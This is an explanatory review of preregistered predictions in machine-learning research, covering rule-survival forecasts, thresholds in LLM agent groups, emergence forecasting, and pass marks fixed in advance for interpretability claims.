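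Each correlation covers only three or four rules, so the positive and negative results are all weak evidence. With three rules and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. With four, a random ranking gives +0.8 or better one time in six. The second prediction failed more clearly. The models kept the "a" and "an" rule, which had a ratio of 2.50, and a rule about negation, which had 4.85, but lost the gender rules, which had a higher ratio of 6.94.

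Both predictions failed, but the result that would have falsified the theory did not occur. For that result, the models had to keep the two rules with the lowest ratios and lose the two with the highest. If only rules with valid controls count, this cannot happen in a setting with three such rules, because the middle rule would have to be both kept and lost. Its absence is therefore very weak evidence for the theory.

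A check found a serious fault in the counting program, which recognised only names that form a single token. None of the girls' names in the test is a single token in the web vocabulary, so the program recorded no cases for them. The ratios that decided the predictions each depended on between 5 and 85 cases. With counts this small, a single case can change the ranking. For example, four cases for a rule and one against give a ratio of 2.5, but a second case against would reduce it to 1.7.

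The failed predictions are weak evidence against the theory itself, because the counting program did not measure the quantity in the theory. They still count as failures, since the forecast depended on both the theory and the program. Testing the program on a small sample of web text before registration would probably have exposed the problem.

### What a repaired count is worth

After the failure, Li and Sreedhar found that a simpler count, using only pairs of adjacent tokens, fits the results. On web text it gives 4,547 cases for the pronoun rule and 9,908 against, a ratio of 0.46. For "herself" and "himself" the counts are 28 and 57, a ratio of about 0.50. These are the only ratios below 1 in either corpus, and the models lost both rules on web text. The boundary between surviving and lost rules would then lie at 1, where the evidence is evenly balanced, as the theory's basic idea suggests.

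The fit is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been, because Li and Sreedhar already knew which rules the count had to separate from the others. A random ranking of six rules puts a given pair at the bottom one time in 15, or about 7%. The chance of a lucky fit grows with every count they try, and they report two, including the one that failed.

The new count may also not measure support for the pronoun rule. In "Sue cried because she", the name and the pronoun are not adjacent, so a count of adjacent pairs cannot connect them. The count probably measures mainly how common "she" is compared with "he". That relative frequency may well be what influences a small model, but this is a different theory from one about how often the rule holds.

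One experiment came close to testing the repair on new data. The researchers already had the ratio of 0.46 from the new count when they chose the doses for the pronoun edits, and they used it as a target. If a ratio this low causes the loss on web text, a similar ratio should cause it in TinyStories. The nearest dose left a ratio of 0.49, and all three seeds lost the rule. But the "a" and "an" rule also failed at that dose, so the gate voided the result. The other edits somewhat support a boundary near 1, although they used different ways of counting the evidence.

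Li and Sreedhar set aside three more seeds for a replication. They chose the seed numbers before training, trained 18 models with the same settings as the original grid, and did not look at the results. They registered two predictions, which the frozen code is to score only once, and they also planned to use this replication to test the repaired theory. No results from these seeds appear to have been published.

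Analyzing the models trained with new seeds will show whether the same rules survive. It will be a weaker test of the choice of count, because the models learned from the same two corpora and the ratios will still be 0.46 and 0.50. If the web models again lose the two gender rules and keep the others, the repaired count will fit, but so will any other count that ranks those two rules lowest. A more demanding test would use a third corpus or new rules. Before training, the researchers would calculate the ratios and predict that models will lose every rule with a ratio below 1.

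## Transition points forecast from smaller experiments

Unlike Li and Sreedhar, the researchers in two other studies had formulas that gave definite numbers. Each team measured a small system, calculated where a threshold should lie in a larger one, and checked the result without refitting any constant. One study went from a single language model to a group of 32 that exchange messages, and the other from models with 3 billion parameters to models with 7 and 13 billion. In both studies, the researchers counted answers and did not look at activations, so the results are relevant to how to test a forecast, not to any mechanism inside a network.

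### From one model to a group

When language models discuss whether a claim is true, the group can settle on the wrong answer even if most members started out right. In the September preprint *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) asked whether this depends on how many messages each member reads. Each group had 32 agents, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The experimenter gave each agent an initial answer about whether a climate claim was true. In each of eight rounds, the agents wrote short arguments for their current answers, read some of the others' arguments and answered again.

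The control parameter α sets how many sources each agent reads, and a larger α means fewer sources. An agent that has already accepted r sources accepts the next candidate with probability e^(−αr). At α = 0.435, it always accepts the first candidate, then accepts each further one with probability 65% until it has two sources, 42% until it has three, and so on. On average, it ends up with 6.4 of the 31 possible sources.

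To find out how a single agent responds, Fukushima asked an isolated model 31,824 questions, varying the number of messages and how many of them argued for the correct side. A fit to the answers gave

log odds of a correct answer = 0.725 + 0.419 × (correct-side messages) − 0.568 × (wrong-side messages)

The constant 0.725, which Fukushima calls the field, is the model's bias before it receives any input. It corresponds to a 67% chance of a correct answer and depends on how the claim is worded.

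This curve also determines how a group should develop. If 30% of the agents are right, about 30% of the messages argue for the correct side, and the curve gives the share of agents that will be right in the next round. With the constants above, and allowing for chance in which messages an agent reads, that share is 18% when everyone reads ten messages and 37% when everyone reads five. Repeating the calculation brings the share to about 1% with ten messages and about 90% with five. A wrong majority influences agents less when they read fewer messages, so their initial leaning towards the correct answer can win. Fukushima calculated that, as the number of messages falls, the wrong consensus can no longer sustain itself at 6.4 messages, or α = 0.435.

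### The registered value and the result

Fukushima registered a predicted threshold of α = 0.435 ± 0.03 before running any groups. The prediction would be tested on groups that start with at most 8 of their 32 agents right. A group ends in a wrong consensus if no more than 40% of its agents are right at the end. The measured threshold would be the α at which the share of these groups ending in a wrong consensus falls below 20%.

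| α | Sources read on average | Groups | Share ending wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 10 | 56 | 98% |
| 0.30 | 8 | 56 | 96% |
| 0.38 | 7 | 32 | 97% |
| 0.45 | 6 | 80 | 91% |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 32 | 91% |
| 1.00 | 3.7 | 32 | 75% |

The share fell as α rose, as the theory implies, but it never came near 20%, so there is no measured value to compare with 0.435. Fukushima reports the prediction as rejected. Even groups that started with 24 agents right reached a correct consensus in only 28% to 45% of cases.

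The rule was partly at fault. Its threshold of 0.435 describes where groups settle after unlimited rounds, but the experiment stopped after eight, and groups change slowly near the threshold. When Fukushima simulated the predicted behaviour for eight rounds, the share ending wrong fell below 20% only at α = 0.63. The registered forecast would therefore have failed even if the theory had been right, and running this simulation before registration would have revealed the mismatch.

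The short experiment doesn't explain the result at α = 1.0, where the simulation gave 0.1% and the observed share was 75%. The field was wrong because it came from 17 calibration claims, while the groups discussed four other claims with fields of only 0.16 to 0.55. If an agent reads three messages for each side, a field of 0.725 gives log odds of 0.28, or a 57% chance of a correct answer. A field of 0.3 gives log odds of −0.15, or a 46% chance, because wrong-side messages carry more weight. A modest error in the field therefore reverses the direction in which an evenly divided group moves.

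Fukushima then put each claim's own field into the model, keeping the message weights from the calibration claims. Simulated groups that started with few correct agents now ended wrong in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 75% to 99% in the experiment. Fukushima did not fit any constant to the groups, but chose which constant to correct after seeing the forecast fail.

### Registered items and later calculations

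Fukushima registered two other items. One was a table of what three explanations of the field predict. The explanations are that groups might drift towards affirming whatever a claim states, towards false content, or towards what the model already believes. To distinguish between them, Fukushima reversed the wording of the four claims, for example from "The polar bear population has been growing" to "The polar bear population has not been growing". Only a bias towards affirmation predicts that groups will agree with both versions. In the new groups, 98% to 100% of agents on average ended up affirming the reversed claims, as most had affirmed the originals. The registered test therefore clearly favoured a bias towards affirmation, although the prediction was of a direction rather than a number.

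The remaining item was a rule for choosing eight of twenty claims for an experiment with a second model, Qwen3 8B. Such a rule stops a researcher from picking claims after seeing which ones fit, but it doesn't predict what the groups will do.

The preprint's most accurate forecasts were not registered. For each Qwen claim, Fukushima used the single model's answers to calculate the transition point, which is the share of agents that must start out right for the correct side to win. In the eight-claim experiment, 11 combinations of claim and α had a transition point, and the calculated values were off by 0.04 on average. Guessing the mean of the 11 observed values every time would have been off by about 0.16, so the calculation captures real differences between claims, although the 11 points come from only six claims.

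Fukushima calculated the published values after the group results were known. The fit used no group results, but knowing them can still influence how someone settles the details of a procedure. The selection rule needed an earlier version of the calculation, which existed before the experiment and predicted the same kind of outcome as the published version in 15 of the 16 combinations. The preprint's main text includes the Qwen results among the unregistered predictions, but the supplement's list omits them.

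These successes concern the share of agents who start out right, not the critical value of α. Fukushima classifies the disappearance of the wrong consensus as predicted but not observed. One Qwen claim comes close to showing this disappearance. According to the later calculation, a wrong consensus was possible at α = 0.30 but not at 0.55. Of ten groups that started with four agents right, none ended right at 0.30 and all did at 0.55.

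### What a timestamp and a hash prove

For each registered file, Fukushima recorded a timestamp and a SHA-256 hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any edit changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A reader who had received the hash on 23 August, the date of the main prediction, could therefore check that the file released later is the original.

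However, the hash contains no date, and the owner can set the local timestamp, as in Li and Sreedhar's repository. The owner can also edit a file and calculate a new hash. Because both records stayed in the project's repository, they show that a file matches its recorded hash, but only Fukushima's word supports the claim that the file preceded the data. Sending the hash to an outside registry beforehand would have shown that the prediction came first without revealing it. This lack of proof matters little for the threshold, because nobody gains by backdating a forecast that failed, but it matters more for the table of explanations, where the prediction succeeded.

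### A law for abilities that appear with scale

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. If every small model scores at chance, the results form a flat line that doesn't show at what scale performance will rise.

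Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to move the rise into view. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss L, the average error in predicting text, where lower is better. Performance stays flat until the loss falls to some value E and then rises in a straight line:

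performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the flat level and A the slope. The position of the bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^q + C

To predict the bend for a model without fine-tuning, the researchers set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, between five and seven. Suppose k, q and C have the invented values 0.05, 1.5 and 1.7. The bend is then at a loss of 2.61 with 1,000 examples, 2.19 with 100, and 1.80 with five. A researcher whose best model has a loss of 2.0 can observe the first two bends and extrapolate to the third.

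Snell and colleagues fitted all the constants to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model from the public OpenLLaMA series. They compared the predicted bends with those in the full results, which included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They also withheld later checkpoints of the small model to test how far ahead, in training computation, the method could predict.

| Benchmark | Predicted loss | Measured loss | 90% interval | Reach |
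| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical judgements) | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions fall within 0.1 of the measured loss, the margin that Snell and colleagues counted as success. But that margin is wide. It is the difference in loss between the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, which were trained on the same amount of text. The stated uncertainty was also too small, since two of the four 90% intervals don't contain the measured loss.

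The method failed abruptly with less data. Removing the last small checkpoint raised the error for CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985, and removing the last three raised the error for MMLU from 0.041 to 0.664. For GSM8K, the prediction failed narrowly with three checkpoints removed but succeeded with four removed, and the figure of 3.9 includes that later success. The error also depended on the choice of fine-tuning examples. The researchers drew two random samples of each size, and for CommonsenseQA, using only one set of samples gave an error of 1.557, while using only the other gave 0.035.

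This was a test on held-out data, but not a forecast, because the larger models already existed. The researchers also compared their formula with a plain power law on the same four benchmarks, so the evidence for the formula's shape is not fully independent of the test. They made one forecast, for APPS, a benchmark of hard programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 0.16% of these problems, and the researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion. Checking the forecast would require a much larger model trained on the same data, which they did not have.

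### Whether the jump comes from the measure

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case, scores such as exact match rise sharply while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) traces the effect to scores of the form xⁿ. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gets about 0.1% of answers right. At 70% per token, it gets 3% of answers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%. On a graph with only a few model sizes, this looks like a sudden new ability.

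If that were the whole explanation, forecasting would be easier, because a researcher could extrapolate the smooth measure and convert the result. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a case that partly fits. A regression on weaker models predicted the accuracy of stronger ones at every step of a problem except the last. The paper suggests that this happens because errors accumulate from step to step.

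A smooth measure can also hide a jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues argue this for multiple-choice questions in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). One smooth measure in the dispute is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. With four options, a model that is always certain of A scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, but neither model can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The score may therefore improve gradually before the ability appears.

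Snell and colleagues add that the performance curves for MMLU and CommonsenseQA still bend when measured with continuous log probabilities. They also note that the discontinuous measure is often the one that matters in practice, since a program with one wrong character may not run. Researchers therefore have to check for each task whether a jump still appears under a different metric, and they have to specify the metric before making a forecast.

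### Forecasts since 2025

Later work has not produced a general forecasting method. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better metrics remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists forecasting a threshold from small-scale measurements as an open problem.

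Chance in training is one thing that makes transition points hard to forecast. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of five sizes with ten seeds each. On a task that requires repeating a sequence, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but some smaller models never did. The successful models learned the task at widely different points in training. A threshold in model size is therefore a range over which success becomes more likely, and a forecast should give a probability of success for each size. Snell and colleagues had a single training run per size, so their errors don't include variation between seeds.

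Baherwani and colleagues also took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint fell short mainly because these patterns had not yet formed.

A signal inside the network can help forecast when an individual run will acquire an ability. The earlier formula, based on batch size and context size, gives the same emergence point for every seed with the same settings. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models and artificial languages, instead used the head that copies information about each token into the next, which the induction head depends on. In 30 runs with the same settings but different seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the copying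 head passed a fixed score. Howe then froze a rule in a public repository, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal. The rule was right in 10 of 10 new runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a new language.

The training loss could rank the 30 runs with the same correlation of 0.977, but it gave only 50 steps of warning.

Other tests showed the limits of the rule. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, which put it outside the fixed interval. Howe replaced the interval with a proportional one, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the signal appears, and it covered all five runs in a new blind test. The new interval is much less precise. It is about 1,400 steps wide for a typical run in the original setting, where all 30 runs fell within 1,750 steps of each other. Howe also built a language in which the copying head is useful on its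 own and induction can't form. The signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs, as Howe had predicted. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour.

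## Pass marks fixed in advance for claims about internal features

Howe's forecasts were about when an ability would appear, which anyone can verify from the checkpoints. A claim about what a model's activations contain is harder to check, because someone has to decide what score is high enough to support it. If a probe finds the right cell of a maze in 20% of cases, one reader may say that the model represents the maze and another that it doesn't. A researcher who preregisters the claim writes down which score will count as success before seeing any results.

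### What the document contains

A preregistration for a model experiment needs a hypothesis, a data split, a metric, a numerical pass mark and a rule for inconclusive results. Suppose the hypothesis is that a model tracks the number of open brackets. The researcher will train a probe on 8,000 texts and test it once on 2,000 others. Her metric is the probe's accuracy minus that of a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network, and the claim passes if the difference is at least 0.10. If the 95% confidence interval includes 0.10, she will report the result as inconclusive.

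Hofman and colleagues divide the document into two forms. Before training any model, the researcher uses the first form to state the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metrics and the baselines. When her model is final but untested, she uses the second to record the model's settings, any changes of plan, and whether she has already accessed the test data.

Six doctoral students tried these forms in 90-minute sessions, predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. Hofman and colleagues had to remind several of them to commit to a variable or a data transformation before training. One student had registered a plan to replace missing answers with the mean, and kept to it despite later preferring the most common answer. When the interviewers asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that would reuse the test data. A line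 such as "we will handle missing values" therefore isn't enough, because it doesn't specify the method, which the form is supposed to fix in advance.

### A theory of encoding that failed twice

In a 2026 forum post, a researcher tested a theory of what small transformers encode. Earlier work had shown that a network trained on sequences of Othello moves encodes the board state in its activations. The theory generalised this result to say that activations contain a feature if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. The "only if" half was risky because Hu and colleagues had cited models that encode properties their task doesn't require.

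The researcher first examined five kinds of data without registering predictions, including Othello games, Bach's music and flight records. The sixth kind was paths through mazes, where a model needs the current cell and the goal to predict the next step, but not the starting cell. On 27 May the researcher committed a prediction to a public repository: late in the path, a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.152 before rounding, so the prediction failed.

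The researcher then weakened the theory by adding a second mechanism, called carry-through. Attention copies tokens forward from distinct places in the input, so a feature with its own place there, like the starting cell, can persist in later layers even if it is useless. Features that the model would have to compute should still be absent unless it needs them. The revised theory accounted for the maze result, but new data could still prove it wrong.

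The next test used records of requests to a NASA web server in 1995, with predictions committed on 31 May. The size category of a session's first request is in a fixed place, so carry-through implied a gap of at least 0.10, and the measured gap was 0.168. The running count of large responses has to be added up and was supposedly useless, so the theory implied a gap of at most 0.10, but the measured gap was 0.291.

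The count tends to rise during a session, so a probe could predict it from position alone. To test for this, the researcher compared only requests at the same position and, separately, removed the part of the count that position predicts. The stricter control still left a gap of 0.22. Neither control was in the registered plan, but adding them late didn't cause the failure, because they were attempts to explain it away.

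The weaker theory's prediction that models copy information forward held, but its prediction that they leave out what they don't need failed. By the post's count, the first prediction, carry-through, passed both of its tests. But the idea came from the maze result, so only the server logs tested it on new data. Even that success may be unsurprising, because copying information forward is much of what attention does. The researcher gives carry-through a roughly 40% chance of passing its next serious test.

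The pass mark also had no margin around it. A feature would have counted as encoded with a gap of 0.11 and as absent with a gap of 0.09, although averages over five seeds may not be precise enough to distinguish the two.

### A verdict that depends on the whole interval

In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) used a rule that takes uncertainty into account. The July preprint studies Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features, and researchers hope each one has a single meaning. The dictionary here has about 16,000 features, of which roughly 82 are active at a time.

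Holonomy is a measure of curvature. If you carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole, without ever turning it, it comes back rotated by 90 degrees because the Earth's surface is curved. On a flat floor, it would come back unchanged. Richards measured this rotation on small loops in activation space and divided it by the area inside the loop. Distance along a loop is how much the output of the model's next layer changes, and that layer can stretch the space differently at different points.

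Each loop lies in a plane defined by two directions. Richards predicted more holonomy in planes with two active features than in planes with one active and one inactive feature, reasoning that curvature concentrates where meaning does. The experiment compared the two kinds of plane at 390 passages of text. An effect had to reach 25% to matter, which is ln 1.25 = 0.223 on the analysis's log scale.

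| Position of the 95% interval | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely above 0.223 | Corroborated |
| Entirely below 0.223 | Falsified |
| Includes 0.223 | Inconclusive |
| No fair comparison possible | Undefined |

The first three rows form a three-way rule, which is stricter than a pass mark alone. An estimate of 0.25 with an interval from 0.10 to 0.40 would pass a mark of 0.223. Under the three-way rule it is inconclusive, because the data also fit an effect of 0.10, less than half the pass mark.

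The stricter rule requires more data, and Richards seems to have underestimated how much. The planned sample size was meant to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of exactly 25%. But an effect of that size would almost always give an inconclusive result, since a 95% interval includes the true value 95% of the time. With the precision the study achieved, the true effect would have had to be about 60% for a 90% chance of the verdict "corroborated".

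The result was −0.294, with an interval from −0.440 to −0.149. Planes with two active features had about 26% less holonomy, the reverse of the prediction, so the verdict was "falsified". Richards also describes the reduction as material. The direction of the effect is clear, but the interval includes −0.223, so a reduction of at least 25% would be inconclusive under the same rule applied in the other direction.

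"Falsified" can also mean only that an effect is smaller than the pass mark. A second hypothesis was that holonomy rises with the size of the activation's component in the plane. The estimate was −0.094, with an interval from −0.227 to 0.039. This hypothesis was also labelled falsified, although the data are compatible with no effect. It would be labelled falsified even if there were a real increase of 10%, measured precisely enough.

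The third hypothesis ranked planes with two random directions below the other two kinds. Activations had much smaller components in the random planes, so Richards could not match those planes with the others and left the hypothesis undefined. Li and Sreedhar's scoreboard for the pronoun rule has a similar category for predictions that cannot be scored.

Richards revised the design once, after noticing that the variance used for planning came from the wrong place in the network. The correction used only reserved passages, and Richards froze the new version before the main measurements. The frozen design still had faults that nobody had noticed. The active planes used the strongest usable pair of features, so they differed from the controls in strength as well as in the number of active features. A later check found that distortion of the arrows as they moved around the loop accounted for 40%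 of the variation in the difference between active and control planes. The measured contrast may therefore partly reflect stretching and shearing instead of rotation.

A pass mark doesn't address this problem, because it sets how large a difference must be but doesn't establish what the difference means. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* proposes that researchers write a numbered list of their assumptions and supply, for each one, a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it. Writing such a list before the freeze might have led Richards to a better control.

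### Six predictions for each of five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) registered predictions for several models in turn. Their November preprint is about solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then calculates correctly from the mistake. The problems were determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a direction in the activations that separates minus from plus, and the pass marks. They reserved another 2,253 cases for the test.

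For most models, the six predictions were roughly these:

1. The decision for the wrong sign peaks late in the network.
2. Certain late layers push towards the sign that the model writes.
3. The chosen direction separates cases where the model wrote a minus from those where it wrote a plus.
4. Removing the direction, or the layers' contributions, weakens the wrong sign.
5. The same signal also affects correct answers, in a specified way.
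6. Steering against the direction changes wrong signs, while a random direction of the same size does nothing.

The table gives the scorecard, with the results for the sixth prediction on determinants at the strongest steering.

| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Not scored | Mark for changed signs | Signs changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | at least 5% | 27.3% |
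| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at least 20% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | at most 10% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 43.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 24.0% |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 1 | 1 | | |

Agarwal and colleagues report this as 23 of 29. One of the 23 is Llama's steering test, which they added after the freeze and label exploratory. The labels are also inconsistent across models. Mistral and Phi both passed the first prediction on determinants and narrowly missed it on integration, Mistral with 55.7% against a mark of 60% and Phi with 92.2% against 95%. They count Mistral's result as a near miss but Phi's as confirmed, because Phi's plan specified a pooled verdict. If both are counted as near misses and the exploratory test is left out, the score is 21 of 28. However, the reported total also excludes a separate plan for Llama on integration,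 under which Llama met 11 of 12 marks.

The one miss resembles one of the near misses. In both Qwen and Gemma, the minus and plus cases fell in reverse order along the chosen direction at most of the layers examined, and in the correct order at only one. Each plan defined its own margin for a near miss, so the same pattern could count as a miss under one plan and a near miss under another.

Gemma's near misses were at layers 55 and 58, which the plan had specified, but the test cases later pointed to layers 58 and 60. Agarwal and colleagues kept the original layers for the scorecard, as a preregistration requires. The main text of the preprint, however, reports Gemma's steering results for layers 58 and 60. It describes these layers as fixed using the first batch of cases, whereas according to the appendix they were identified using the held-out data. If the appendix is right, the steering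 results are weaker evidence than the scorecard.

The plan for Phi included a prediction that steering would fail. In 97% of the determinant errors where Phi clearly favoured the wrong sign, the decision peaked in the last quarter of the network. This was the highest share among the five models. Yet knowing where the decision peaked was not enough to reverse it in most cases. Steering changed only 4.1% of Phi's signs, because the wrong sign's logit led by a median of 17.8 and steering reduced that lead by about 8 on average.

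The researchers froze the plans between 31 August and 15 September, as they worked through the models, and used lessons from earlier models to set later marks. According to the preprint, each plan preceded the test of its own model, so using those lessons was legitimate. But this means the study didn't apply one theory with fixed marks to five models. The theory didn't predict that Phi would be the exception. The marks came from the first batch, which included 101 of Phi's errors, and in the test the pattern held in 227 more.

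### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a general procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate, with three stages:

1. Predict. The researcher derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers the rule for making it, and only then generates the test data. She tests the rule blind on models that played no part in developing it.
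2. Intervene. She alters the mechanism directly, for example by editing weights, and compares the effect with controls and across several strengths.
3. Validate. She tests whether the claim itself holds under new conditions, with every setting of the method unchanged.

Bugaud's example is a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. The mechanism is a set of internal dimensions that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the rule's blind predictions reached an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that the rule ranks a randomly chosen network with the predicted property above one without it 97% of the time. At the registered cut-off, 97.8% of the networks the rule flagged had the property, and the rule flagged 92.0% of all the networks that had it. All 393 interventions on the mechanism broke the behaviour, and the claim held in all 160 tests at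 12.5 times the original scale.

Each replication here is a separately trained network, so the result is evidence about networks of this type in general. With no failures in 160 independent tests, the true failure rate is probably below 2%. Claims could also fail the pass marks, as 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses did. However, training hundreds of networks is feasible only when they are small, not when they are the size of Llama-3.3-70B. For the third stage, Agarwal and colleagues could instead have set the pass marks for one model and applied them unchanged to the other four.

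The procedure also needs a rule for when to stop collecting data. A researcher who checks her interval after every batch and stops as soon as it reaches the pass mark will pass too often. Richards avoided this by analysing the data only once. For interventions on circuits, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers statistical guarantees that hold even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly during data collection.

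### Are the marks arbitrary?

The pass marks of 0.10 for the probes and 25% for holonomy are open to question, because researchers have little to derive such numbers from. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, notes that interpretability research has no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

Fixing a pass mark in advance can be useful even if the mark is somewhat arbitrary, because the main purpose is to stop the researcher from changing it after seeing the result. Readers who disagree with the mark can apply their own to the published value. With a mark of 0.20, the prediction about the maze's starting cell would have passed, but the one about the server logs would still have failed.

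A pass mark can be well justified and still be a poor test. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four marks for a complete description of a small network that checks brackets, and justified each of them. But the description consisted of the network's own weights in a simplified form, so it was certain to meet the mark that compared it with the network. Two more marks compared quantities that are mathematically equal. The description missed the fourth, the only real test, by a factor of 1.74. McCann says all this openly, and other comparisons in the preprint, between separately trained networks, could fail and did. Hofman and colleagues concede that a researcher can register a metric that is a poor proxy for what matters, and that registration does not fix this.

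Researchers can find out whether a prediction is risky by asking people who haven't seen the results. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), TurnTrout asked readers for probabilities about a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. Two readers gave probabilities of 60% and 70% that a probe halfway through the network would locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy, so neither was sure of the outcome.

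### Predictions that readers never see

Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that registration alone doesn't stop researchers from publishing only the predictions that pass. They point to registered reports, in which reviewers accept the plan before the experiment, so that publication doesn't depend on the result. They also require authors to report every registered analysis and every deviation. TurnTrout made a simpler commitment to share the maze results whether or not they were impressive.

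Registering after private trial runs is also acceptable if the document mentions them. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of evaluation methods, states in its registration that three of the training runs in one experiment preceded the freeze and ten followed it. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) chose its settings on other data while its evaluation data stayed sealed, and it calls this choice legitimate but "not blind".

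Hofman and colleagues also note that the people who preregister may already be the most careful. If registered studies turn out to be more reliable, the reason may be that more careful people register, not that registration improves their work.

### Dates that the researcher keeps

All three studies rely on records in the researchers' own repositories. Hofman and colleagues suggest that committing the forms to a code repository could be a light but effective procedure, since most projects already use one. But the repository's owner controls the dates, as with Li and Sreedhar's and Fukushima's records. Registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted supply an independent date. They also let the author keep the document private until publication, which addresses one student's worry that others might copy registered ideas.

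In the study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues committed the held-out cases together with each plan, so readers can check that the cases did not change. But they already had those cases when they froze the plans, and even an independent timestamp couldn't prove that they hadn't measured them. Bugaud requires researchers to generate the test data after registration, which rules out earlier measurement, provided that someone else has dated the registration.

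### What registration costs exploratory work

One of the students feared that preregistration would limit creativity. Another was enthusiastic but thought it would have ruled out an earlier project that had led to important insights about transformers. The student then realised that the project had been exploratory, and that preregistration was never meant for such work. Hofman and colleagues let researchers examine basic properties of the data before the first form, report changes of plan in the second, and explore freely afterwards, as long as they label the results. The carry-through idea, for example, came from an unplanned look at a failure and was then tested in a separate registered test.

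Writing down the pass marks takes little time, according to the forum post. Having enough data can be a bigger problem, because cases reserved for the test can't help the researcher find the mechanism. Qwen made only 36 usable sign errors on integration by parts, and Agarwal and colleagues reserved 26 of them for the test, which left 10 for discovery. With so few cases, a researcher may do better to explore all of them, publish the result as exploratory, and register a prediction for errors not yet collected.

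## Predicting a model's errors on new kinds of input

The preregistered test of sign errors used new cases of the same two kinds of problem. A deployed model also receives inputs unlike those its developers tested. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) examined whether knowing a mechanism helps predict which of these inputs the model will get wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared their methods with simpler ones that don't require knowing the mechanism.

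### Locating a variable by swapping activations

The methods start from a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. In the sentence about Mary and John, the right answer is the name that occurs only once. According to the hypothesis, the model works out whether that name came first or second, then outputs the name it finds at that position. The position is a causal variable, an intermediate result that the output depends on.

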